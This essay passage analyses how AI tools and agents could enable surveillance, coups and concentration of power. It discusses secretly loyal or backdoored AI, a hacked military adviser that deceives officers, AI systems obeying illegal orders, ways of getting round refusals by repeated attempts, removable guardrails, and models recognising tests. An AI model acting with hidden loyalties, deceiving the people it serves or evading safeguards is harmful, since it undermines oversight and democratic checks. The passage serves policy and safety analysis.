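Some people who fear AI-assisted weapons see surveillance as part of the solution. In the earlier example of 100 groups trying to make a weapon, stopping 80 of them in time would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10 to 2 per cent. The case for surveillance grows stronger as AI tools improve, because a dangerous project may need fewer people and leave fewer traces. Martin accepts in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that enhanced surveillance could be necessary against rogue actors using dangerous AI.

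But searching a large population for 100 small groups would produce mostly false flags, because the targets are so rare. Another way to find them is to check orders for synthetic DNA, which monitors a few suspicious purchases and leaves most people's conversations alone. These checks would miss an attack that needs only a computer, so the argument for wider surveillance is stronger for attacks of that kind.

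Canada is already having a version of this debate. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, some people renewed calls for state control of AI systems. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group, opposes this, according to Western Standard's *Report warns government-controlled AI could erode privacy and free expression in Canada*. The group doubts that tighter control would have prevented the shooting and blames wider failures in existing institutions. It also objects to a bill that could require companies to keep data about users' communications for up to a year, which it says would let the authorities build detailed profiles of Canadians.

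The most serious objection to defensive surveillance is that temporary powers tend to become permanent. Martin describes a surveillance state that begins as an emergency measure against AI misuse or an AI takeover and never ends. He also lists lasting totalitarianism made possible by tool AI among the main misuse dangers, so surveillance meant to prevent misuse could lead to another form of it. He considers worldwide totalitarianism fairly implausible and a modest increase in authoritarianism more likely, though he bases these judgments on intuition.

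American history offers some support for the worry. The Patriot Act, signed the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, expanded the government's power to monitor communications. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020. Expiry dates can therefore work, but here they ended few of the powers, and only after almost two decades.

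AI would also remove one of the usual reasons for ending an emergency surveillance programme, which is its cost. Once the danger had passed, a government that employed 174,000 people to read messages would face pressure to cut the expense, while one that used an AI system costing a few thousand dollars a day would face almost none.

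## Power in the hands of whoever controls the tools

A ruler can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but surveillance cannot make police officers, judges or soldiers obey. Their freedom to refuse protects everyone else less if the ruler needs fewer of them, and AI tools might reduce the number needed.

### What makes power hard to take back

Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains control over others and the usual checks can no longer limit or reverse that control. Those checks include elections, courts, competitors, journalists, strikes, rival states and subordinates who refuse orders.

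Market share, wealth and military strength do not by themselves give anyone unchecked power. A court can still break up a company that sells 90 per cent of the world's AI services. A billionaire can buy newspapers and fund candidates, but cannot order anyone's arrest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its presidents still had to face elections.

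Such advantages concentrate power when they disable the checks on whoever holds them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions one legal way a company could do this, but makes no claim about how plausible it is. An AI company with a monopoly might outgrow the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources. If it began with 5 per cent of national output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would produce more than half of the total after eight years. By then the government might depend on the company too heavily to regulate it.

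Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, allies changed sides, the population revolted or a foreign army invaded. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make each of these less likely to end a dictatorship. A ruler could replace allies with AI systems and use them to keep the economy running through a general strike. A country far ahead in AI could dominate the states that might otherwise intervene. AI systems could also keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death.

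Bengio made a similar point to Wiblin: an AI-assisted dictatorship would be much harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet regime. Tools could help a great deal with the three methods he mentioned, which were surveillance, shaping public opinion and new weapons. But replacing a dictator's allies and continuing the dictator's policies after death both require agents. A dictator with only tools would be harder to overthrow than past dictators but would still need loyal followers, and successors could change course.

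### Exclusive access to the best AI

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They describe three ways it could help a small group take over a country. The group could have exclusive access to such AI, AI could replace the people whose cooperation the group would otherwise need, or AI that seemed to serve everyone could be secretly loyal to the group.

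Access to the best models could narrow if fewer organisations can build them. The cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and a government might merge rival projects on security grounds. Access could also narrow within each organisation. Employees of AI companies have been able to use versions of models with few safeguards, but companies will probably restrict these versions as models become more dangerous. A chief executive or head of state might then demand an exemption from the restrictions.

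The people who kept their access could have an enormous amount of AI labour. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computers performing 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the number of copies the company could run at once would lie between

10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million and 10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion

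Because the AI copies would run around the clock, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people working ordinary hours. By comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

The company could run a tool on the same computers, but people would have to ask the questions and use the answers. An executive and 20 assistants who can each read 100 pages a day would read 2,100 pages a day, no matter how many copies of the tool were running.

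Written advice from a non-agentic AI could greatly help a leader who wants more power. In recent decades, heads of state have increasingly gained power by removing the limits on their office one at a time. Davidson and colleagues give Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples. A leader attempting this could ask the AI which forgotten emergency powers remain in law, which appointments would change the outcome of a court case, and how to present each step as routine. Opponents with an equally good tool could prepare replies, so the leader would gain most if no one else had one.

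A tool could also help someone seize agents that belong to other people. Suppose a country bans civilian AI agents but allows its army to replace some soldiers with autonomous robots. Someone might use a tool to find a flaw in the robots' software, then disable some of them and take command of the rest. One flaw could affect most of the robots if a single company's AI had designed them. The attackers might not need many robots, because small forces have overthrown governments when nobody else intervened. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

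Tools are much less useful for secretly building an army, another scenario Davidson and colleagues consider. A tool could design a swarm of small armed drones, but thousands of people would have to make and assemble the parts, and at least one would probably reveal the project. To keep it secret, the plotters would need AI agents and robots to do the factory work.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

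People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, according to Davidson and colleagues. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry. An obedient AI system in the attorney general's place would have dismissed the prosecutor, and there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

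Such a system can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. Generals may be reluctant to buy robots that settle constitutional questions for themselves. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

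These robots are agents, and supporters of tools can reasonably answer that a tool replaces nobody who carries a gun or signs a warrant. A little arithmetic shows how much that is worth. If a plot needs n people, and each independently goes along with it with probability q, then

P(nobody refuses or leaks) = q^n

Suppose q, the chance that any one person goes along with a plot and keeps it secret, is 99 per cent. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding any refusal or leak. With 200 people the chance is 13 per cent, and with 20 it is 82 per cent. Agents could bring the number of people needed close to one. A tool could not reduce it that far, but it might reduce it from 200 to 20 by doing the work of analysts, lawyers and planners.

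Real plotters choose people they trust, and a single refusal may not stop them. Soldiers and officials also watch one another, so their refusals are not independent, and many coups have succeeded because everyone expected them to. A tool that predicted who would join, or wrote convincing reports that the army had already changed sides, could make each person more willing to go along.

Supporters of tools recognise part of this problem. Aguirre warns in *Keep the Future Human* that powerful tools could give a very wide range of people help that is both highly capable and highly loyal. Today, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. With a tool that supplied the chemists' knowledge, that person would have fewer people to persuade.

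### AI tax officials

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a government that staffs its tax authority with AI systems and tells them to go after its political opponents, a more ordinary abuse of power than a military coup. Unlike human officials, the systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

Suppose a president wanted to harass 10,000 critics with tax audits. AI agents could open the cases, question the taxpayers and impose the penalties. A non-agentic tool could read every tax return in the country and list the critics whose returns contained real errors, but human officials would have to do the rest. If each official handled 50 cases a year, the campaign would need 200 officials to finish in a year, and any of them might notice that all their cases involved critics of the president.

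But officials can refuse to take part in an abuse of power only if they recognise it. The president's staff could tell the tool to hide each critic among nine other taxpayers with similar errors. The campaign would then need 2,000 officials, but each would see a normal list of justified audits. Only the few people who set the selection rule would know its purpose. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, so AI could make this kind of selective enforcement much easier.

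The need for human cooperation is a strong check on abuse when the act itself is plainly wrong, such as shooting demonstrators, but a weak one when each act is lawful and the abuse is in the choice of targets.

Barak thinks it would be a mistake to rely on developers giving AI agents a conscience, so that they refuse orders as a good official would. An AI in a classified system knows only what its operators show it, whereas a human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press for models that refuse less. Nor does Barak want an AI that leaks secrets as Edward Snowden did, because he considers it undemocratic for AI companies to build systems that make such decisions. If he is right, agents will not make up for the refusals lost when they replace human staff, and keeping people in those jobs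 becomes more important.

He trusts outside oversight more, but warns that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. For example, an inspector who reviews cases manually cannot keep up with a tax authority that uses AI to select them.

### AI with hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve an army or a ministry while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company whose AI systems have replaced its human researchers. The executive could instruct those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could build the same loyalty into the military systems it helped design.

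Davidson and colleagues distinguish secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen. This requires a goal, so a true predictor could not be secretly loyal. But a tool could still contain a backdoor, and its owner could still distort its answers.

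Distorted answers might be enough for a coup. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, which only answers questions. A few conspirators hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers stay in their barracks while the conspirators occupy the government buildings. An army could guard against this by using several independent advisers, because the conspirators would have to corrupt them all.

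Auditors may find hidden loyalties with enough access. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An executive who wanted to hide a loyalty would therefore have a strong reason to deny auditors the data, and could claim to be protecting trade secrets.

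A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, argued that anyone who uses AI agents to seize a country has to trust them with enough power to do it, and that misaligned agents could then keep the country for themselves. A plotter who uses a tool instead runs much less of that risk. A tool-assisted coup therefore threatens human control of AI less, but a careful plotter also has one less reason to hesitate.

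### A small group with a large research lead

The need for helpers would limit a tool's owners least if the tool gave them something so powerful that they could do without help. For example, a company of 30 people might have a research tool that puts them ten years ahead of everyone else in most technical fields. What they could do with that lead would depend on how much labour each discovery requires.

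To make new materials and better aircraft, the company would need factories, suppliers and thousands of workers. It could become very rich, but its power would be visible and it would depend on many people. Davidson and colleagues compare AI with the industrial revolution, which gave Britain the means for military conquest around the world. But thousands of firms shared that industrial power, and huge numbers of people operated the machines. An industry built on tools would still employ many people, while one run by agents might answer to a handful of owners.

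Exploiting software flaws and methods of breaking codes would take far fewer people. The 30 could read generals' messages, blackmail ministers or shut down a power grid within days. They could do terrible damage this way, but 30 people cannot control a country, which would require collecting taxes, policing the streets and putting down resistance every day for years. They could threaten disaster unless everyone obeyed, but the threat would work only until someone found and arrested them.

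The lead becomes much more dangerous if the company asks its tool to design better agents. Turning a predictor into an agent takes little more than connecting software, and a tool ten years ahead could presumably help with the robots too. The owners would then have the workers they lacked. Their need for human cooperation would protect everyone else only until the conversion was complete, so a policy of building tools first needs a way to prevent the conversion or at least detect it.

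While AI only answers questions, dozens of researchers need access to the best model to run experiments, and any of them can raise the alarm. Once agents do the research, the company's leaders can take that access away. Davidson, the report's first author, estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A company whose researchers only used AI to answer questions would probably pull ahead more slowly, giving its rivals more time to catch up.

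An existing government has less need to turn its AI tools into agents, because it already has police, soldiers and tax officials, most of whom obey routine orders without asking why. A takeover that relies on AI tools is therefore more likely to come from a president or a general than from a small company, unless the company first acquires agents or wins over part of the state.

### Using a tool for one drastic act

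Some people concerned about misaligned AI have wanted a small group to have decisive power, at least briefly. They worry that even if one developer builds a safe AGI, another will later build an unsafe one. The first developer could prevent this with a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop every dangerous project. Eliezer Yudkowsky's deliberately blunt example is to burn all the graphics processors, the chips AI runs on.

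A tool would be an attractive way to do this because it would avoid giving a powerful agent a task on which the world depends. Yudkowsky said that if proving one mathematical theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to that plan. He thought a superhuman theorem-prover might not need to be an agent and could be much easier to build safely.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a proposal from 2022, tried to get close to such a plan with an AI that only produces proofs, or an oracle:

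1. Use the AI's answers to earn a very large sum, such as $100 billion.
2. Spend it on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AGI research. The proposal put the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at about $10 billion and $15 billion, so the money would last for years.
3. Use the AI to attack widely used cryptography and find unknown software flaws, so that the agency can see what others are doing.
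4. Persuade researchers to stop, and build support for international bans that friendly governments enforce.

The author had called an earlier version a "stupid plan" to encourage others to improve it, and admitted thinking much less about the last step. One reader replied that it was really two plans, one for making money and one for using that money to save the world.

The first three steps show how much power a tool could give a small private group. The AI would never act, but its owners would have a fortune and a spy agency that could break into much of the world's communications. Under the proposal, the agency would also seek recognition as an international organisation while remaining, in practice, "not very much influenced by any governments". If the agency succeeded, it would be hard to distinguish from the concentration of power that people fear from a coup, even if its founders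 had the best motives. It would need thousands of human employees, who could refuse to take part or expose it.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) argued that merely planning to shut down all other AI projects by force does harm. A group with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, so other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once it had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. Rival laboratories would fear an attack and take more risks to develop the technology first.

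Critch also found a gap in the argument for the plan. Even if somebody has to stop unsafe projects, it does not follow that the first developer has to do it alone. Long before AGI, a developer could show its new capabilities to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers were not the ones planning to use them.

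In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many states and companies could each build part of a worldwide defence. It might include secure networks and devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the idea sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer, deal with countries that refused and decide who controlled the weapons. Another reader asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

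Yudkowsky's reply shows that dividing the work among many states does not by itself limit the power of the finished system. Critch's objection to a single laboratory doing the job still stands, though, because a group of states can at least watch one another. The main disagreement is about whether governments would act in time. As one commenter put it, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who expect governments to fail may still see one drastic act as the only option, though a proof-writing tool does not make that act less extreme.

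### When rulers no longer need workers

People could also lose power without a coup or a secret agency. Governments that depend on oil revenue are often less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from 2025, applies this idea to AI. If AI does most of the valuable work, states and companies have less reason to invest in people or to listen to them.

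Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike that halves their output costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 80 per cent and workers only 10, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent, and the workers have lost most of their bargaining power even though their legal rights haven't changed.

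The series recommends tools as part of the solution, because a tool usually makes a worker more valuable, while an agent can replace the worker. It suggests dividing agency into parts, such as setting goals, understanding the situation, planning and acting, and leaving some of these to people. This would help, but tools can also eliminate jobs. If a tool makes each translator five times as productive and customers buy only twice as much translation, 60 per cent of translators are no longer needed.

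Some of the evidence behind the recommendation is out of date. The series described long tasks as one of the things AI was worst at and predicted that people would keep their advantage for at least a few years. Agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the economic case for keeping people involved, and governments may have to require it.

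Barak is less worried about a permanent underclass as long as democracy survives. Voters in both main American parties dislike AI, so he expects governments to respond if it causes widespread hardship. The Intelligence Curse holds that institutions become unstable once the people they serve have no economic value. The two views differ on whether votes can protect people who have no other power. Oil states are a discouraging comparison, but many never had strong democratic institutions.

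In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls a ban on AGI and superintelligence the "very first and most important step" against concentration of power, because such systems can directly replace people and whole organisations. Power would go to whichever company or government controlled them, or to the systems themselves if nobody did. He does not think a ban alone would be enough, and also proposes remedies such as public ownership.

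The reasoning is sound for scenarios in which AI replaces soldiers and officials, but it does not apply to the tax campaign or the corrupted military adviser, both of which could work with AI that Aguirre would allow. The Intelligence Curse also objects that any body strong enough to lock down AI would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. This objection is much stronger against a government that owns the only advanced AI than against inspectors who can limit computing power but cannot use the AI themselves.

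### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government may also need the cooperation of AI developers. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the clearest test so far of how much effect a developer's refusal has.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of what followed. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The label, traditionally associated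 with foreign adversaries, stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Of the two remaining restrictions, only the one on mass surveillance would still have been disputed in a country that built AI tools but no agents, because surveillance needs only AI that reads and classifies. The dispute over autonomous weapons would not have arisen, since those weapons are agents.

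The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. The majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not question the company's good intentions. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

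Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The September ruling was still in force then.

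Each side can accuse the other of seeking too much power. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves has influence over the state that voters did not give it. The court's concern about this resembles a mild version of the fear of hidden loyalties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has replied that the armed forces should make operational decisions and that the company's exceptions cover only broad areas of use. A government that can punish a supplier for refusing to help with surveillance, meanwhile, has weakened one of the checks on its own conduct.

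Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts could provide such a check, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone. The dispute shows that a government can still make those terms very expensive for the supplier. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Davidson and colleagues also advise armies to buy AI from several companies, which protects an army against one supplier's hidden loyalties but also makes a supplier that refuses easier to replace.

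## Who should have access to the tools

A tool that finds flaws in software is dangerous if everyone has it, because criminals can use it to break into hospital computers. It is also dangerous if only one government has it, because an intelligence agency can then read its opponents' messages, and the opponents have no equally good tool for finding and repairing the flaws. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos from weak actors and concentration of power among strong ones as dangers, alongside loss of control.

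Measures against misuse can make concentration of power worse, and vice versa. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon-design tool to attempt mass murder. If a developer gives the tool to 100 million people, about 100 of them will try. If it gives the tool to 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance that any of them would try is about 0.1 per cent, but those 1,000 people would have an ability that nobody else could match. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution, and doubts that either extreme would end well.

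The conflict between preventing misuse and preventing concentration of power is sharper for some tools than for others. Wide access to a tool that explains tax law carries little risk, because the tool gives terrorists little help. Citizens lose little political power if they cannot use a tool that designs viruses, since it would do little to help them resist their government. It is harder to decide who should have tools that find security flaws, because ordinary organisations need them for defence and attackers can use them immediately. A general predictor could do all three jobs, which is a reason to restrict particular answers before restricting the whole tool.

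### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Weapons risk | Concentration of power | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Highest, because anyone can remove the safeguards | Lowest in principle, though large models need expensive computers | Nobody can recall a released model |
| Hosted access with refusals | Lower, especially from casual users | The company keeps the unrestricted version | Users get round the refusals, or a thief copies the files |
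| Access for vetted users | Lower still if the checks work | Favours established companies and agencies | An insider misuses the tool, or the checks exclude people who need it for defence |
| Government review before release | Lower if reviewers find dangers in time | Gives the state early access and a say over what others may use | Reviewers miss a danger, or officials use reviews to punish companies |
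| Control by a public body or coalition | Low while the files stay secure | Depends on whether the members can restrain one another | A member seizes or leaks the tool, or the members cannot agree |

With hosted access, a company runs the model on its own computers and people use it over the internet. Refusals alone do little to stop a patient attacker, who can try again after each failure. Suppose each attempt to get round them has a 2 per cent chance of success. Someone who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company also monitors requests, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a permanent ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 17 per cent.

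A ban works only if the attacker cannot open another account. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends strict identity checks, like those banks make. Barak adds that detection can deter people from trying. A North Korean intelligence officer might experiment with an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but not if the attempt could expose the whole plan.

Monitoring requires the company to read what people ask. Barak would let only AI monitors see these questions, with clear rules on what the monitors may report and strict limits on how long the company keeps the data. This would protect users from curious employees, but less from a government that ordered the company to change the rules, since the monitors could then search for dissidents as easily as for poisoners.

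Identity checks also let a company give some people stronger tools than others. For example, it could give a hospital's security team a tool to search the hospital's network for flaws, but refuse that tool to anonymous users. However, the checks favour organisations with lawyers and references, and an opposition party in a dictatorship would probably fail any check that the government helped to design.

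Governments have an advantage as reviewers because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that authorities test whether models could help non-experts make such weapons or make the work much easier for experts. It warns that AI may change too quickly for the kind of licensing used for nuclear and chemical plants. Testing is also getting harder because models increasingly recognise tests, according to Transformer's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A true predictor might be easier to review because it would have no motive to behave differently during a test.

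### How a guardrail would judge an answer

A predictor has no motive to refuse a request, so the software around it has to do so. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, people describe a harmful event in ordinary language. The guardrail then withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the log-odds of that event by a set threshold or more, compared with giving no answer.

Suppose H is that a particular user makes a poison gas, and the chance of this is one in a million. If an answer would raise the chance to ten in a million, the log-odds rise by 2.3. With α at 0.1, the software withholds the answer. If the user asks for the boiling point of a common solvent, the chance might rise only to 1.01 in a million. The log-odds then rise by 0.01, so the software releases the answer.

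The result depends heavily on how people define H. Suppose they define it as anyone in the world making a poison gas this year, and the chance of that is already 10 per cent. The dangerous answer would then raise the log-odds by only about 0.00009, roughly a thousandth of the threshold, and the software would release it. The definition has to be narrow enough that one user's contribution noticeably changes the probability.

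Many requests are ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose that a guardrail average the risk over all plausible interpretations of a request. If a request has two equally likely meanings and only one is dangerous, half of that danger counts towards the estimate. The estimate improves if the guardrail knows who is asking and what they have asked before, so it works better when users have less privacy.

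Withholding an answer can do harm. During an outbreak, a doctor might need information about a virus that a terrorist could also use, and people could die if the doctor doesn't get it. Bengio and colleagues base their rule on the assumption that withholding an answer does no harm, and they accept that other situations need a separate analysis.

### Who sets the threshold, and who can remove it

Small changes in a threshold can have large effects. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated runs in which a guardrail vetoed an agent's actions if their estimated chance of causing death exceeded a threshold. One guardrail, which was given the true theory of the simulated world, prevented nearly all deaths when the threshold was low enough, but deaths were common at a threshold of 10 per cent. Repetition can produce this effect even when every estimate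 is right. Ten actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk of death have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one. A more realistic guardrail, which estimated the risks from experience, prevented all deaths at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones.

The lowest possible risk threshold would block too many answers about ordinary medicine and chemistry, so somebody has to decide how many useful answers to give up for each reduction in risk. Bengio and colleagues say that people should define the harmful event, because this is a moral judgement, and that designers should set the limit on total risk. They call choosing the right event a very difficult question and do not try to resolve it.

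In practice the owner would probably decide what H is, and the mathematics works whether or not H is harmful. A government could define H as a large demonstration. The guardrail would then withhold answers about safe meeting places or the legal limits on police powers, while officials used the same predictor without the guardrail. A guardrail that protects the public from weak actors can therefore also strengthen whoever controls it.

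The guardrail sits outside the predictor, so an owner could remove it by deleting a few lines of software. Removing the refusals trained into a conventional model usually means changing the model itself, through further training or by editing its internal parameters. Under hosted access, only the company can delete the guardrail, whereas open weights let anyone do so. A public body could require several officials to approve any change, but this protection would fail if one of them copied the files.

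### Limiting release and sharing control

Aguirre accepts that powerful tools need tight control even if nobody builds AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, similar to those on the details of nuclear weapons and explosives, because people can and generally do remove the safeguards from open models.

He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power. Free operating systems have existed for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. The comparison is incomplete, because Linux, which is free, runs much of the internet though few people use it on their laptops. Open models could similarly give companies and smaller countries an alternative to the leading suppliers without becoming popular with the public.

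Safeguards on hosted models do not solve this problem. In the *Keep the Future Human* chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre points out that a model that refuses to help build a bomb can still concentrate power through uses that its provider allows and profits from. He is writing about AGI, but the point applies equally to a tool that helps one company outcompete all the others.

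Aguirre's alternative is to centralise risk management while spreading the benefits. Governments or non-profit organisations would develop some of the AI, under democratic oversight and strict safety rules. People would have AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests before the provider's, and access would depend on how risky each use was. A government fund could also own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public. Dividends would spread wealth, but they would not let citizens check what officials were doing with the restricted version.

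Bengio has concentrated on preventing anyone from controlling the technology alone. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that even if scientists learned to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop a person, company or government from abusing it. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* offers a "plan B" in case regulation fails to prevent misuse, extreme concentration of power or loss of control.

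Giving a coalition control of a tool reduces the risk of abuse if its members are unlikely to want to abuse it at the same time. Suppose each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to do so. That is the risk if one government has sole control. If three of the five had to agree, and each government's intentions were independent of the others', the risk would fall to about 0.9 per cent. Close allies might want to abuse the tool together, so a coalition of rivals would be safer, though more likely to deadlock.

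The members would also have to decide where to keep the tool. A government with its own copy could ignore the vote, but if there were a single shared copy, the country hosting it would have physical access to it. Separate copies would also give thieves more targets. If each of the five copies had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 per cent.

Bengio believes that LawZero's work could still be misused. As a smaller safeguard, the organisation appointed a board in January 2026, partly to stop the work from becoming "a tool of domination" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and its members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They will help decide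 whom LawZero works with and how it shares its results. The board can withhold a trained model or an unpublished method, but it cannot control what others do with mathematics that LawZero has already published.

### Narrow restrictions or resilience

Barak would accept restrictions that address a specific, measurable risk, but not broad ones based on hypothetical risks. He worries that only a chosen few might be able to use the best AI. If developers trust a model enough to use it for national security or to train its successor, he argues, they should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. He acknowledges that a model with a billion users faces different attacks, but thinks failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed.

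This argument is more convincing about misalignment than about misuse. A model that works reliably for a careful official may well work reliably for a careful member of the public. But a poisoner could use it too, and accurate answers would make the poisoner more dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even less trust in restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information needed to recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would rely mainly on defences at the point where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. This objection also applies to LawZero's guardrail, which forecasts consequences but may lack information about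 who is asking.

They call their approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. The approach includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and AI for defenders. They argue that restrictions reduce resilience by leaving everyone dependent on a few suppliers. A flaw in one widely used model could then affect every product built on it, much as worms once spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. They also recommend promoting open models, but cautiously, because open release could make a superintelligence harder to control.

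The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that restrictions would have to keep growing. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To stop capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

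Their historical examples differ in how well they fit. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software but gave up, and encryption became the basis of online commerce. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, which is not true of a tool that designs viruses. Automated bug-finding programs are a closer match. Anyone can download these programs, and they have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. They have still helped make software safer, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

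The case for resilience is weaker in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would obstruct a novice far more than a state laboratory that already has what it needs. Resilience also requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this. Officials may prefer to restrict AI companies simply because the president can do it with one order.

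Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in their November essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central, with alignment as only one of many others. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time. This brings them close to Barak, who regards refusals as a way to gain time. Their main remaining disagreement is with Aguirre, who thinks strong limits on release are necessary.

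### The restrictions of 2026

The US government and several companies tried versions of these arrangements in 2026. These attempts all involved general models, which people mostly use as agents, but a government or company could restrict a non-agentic tool in the same ways.

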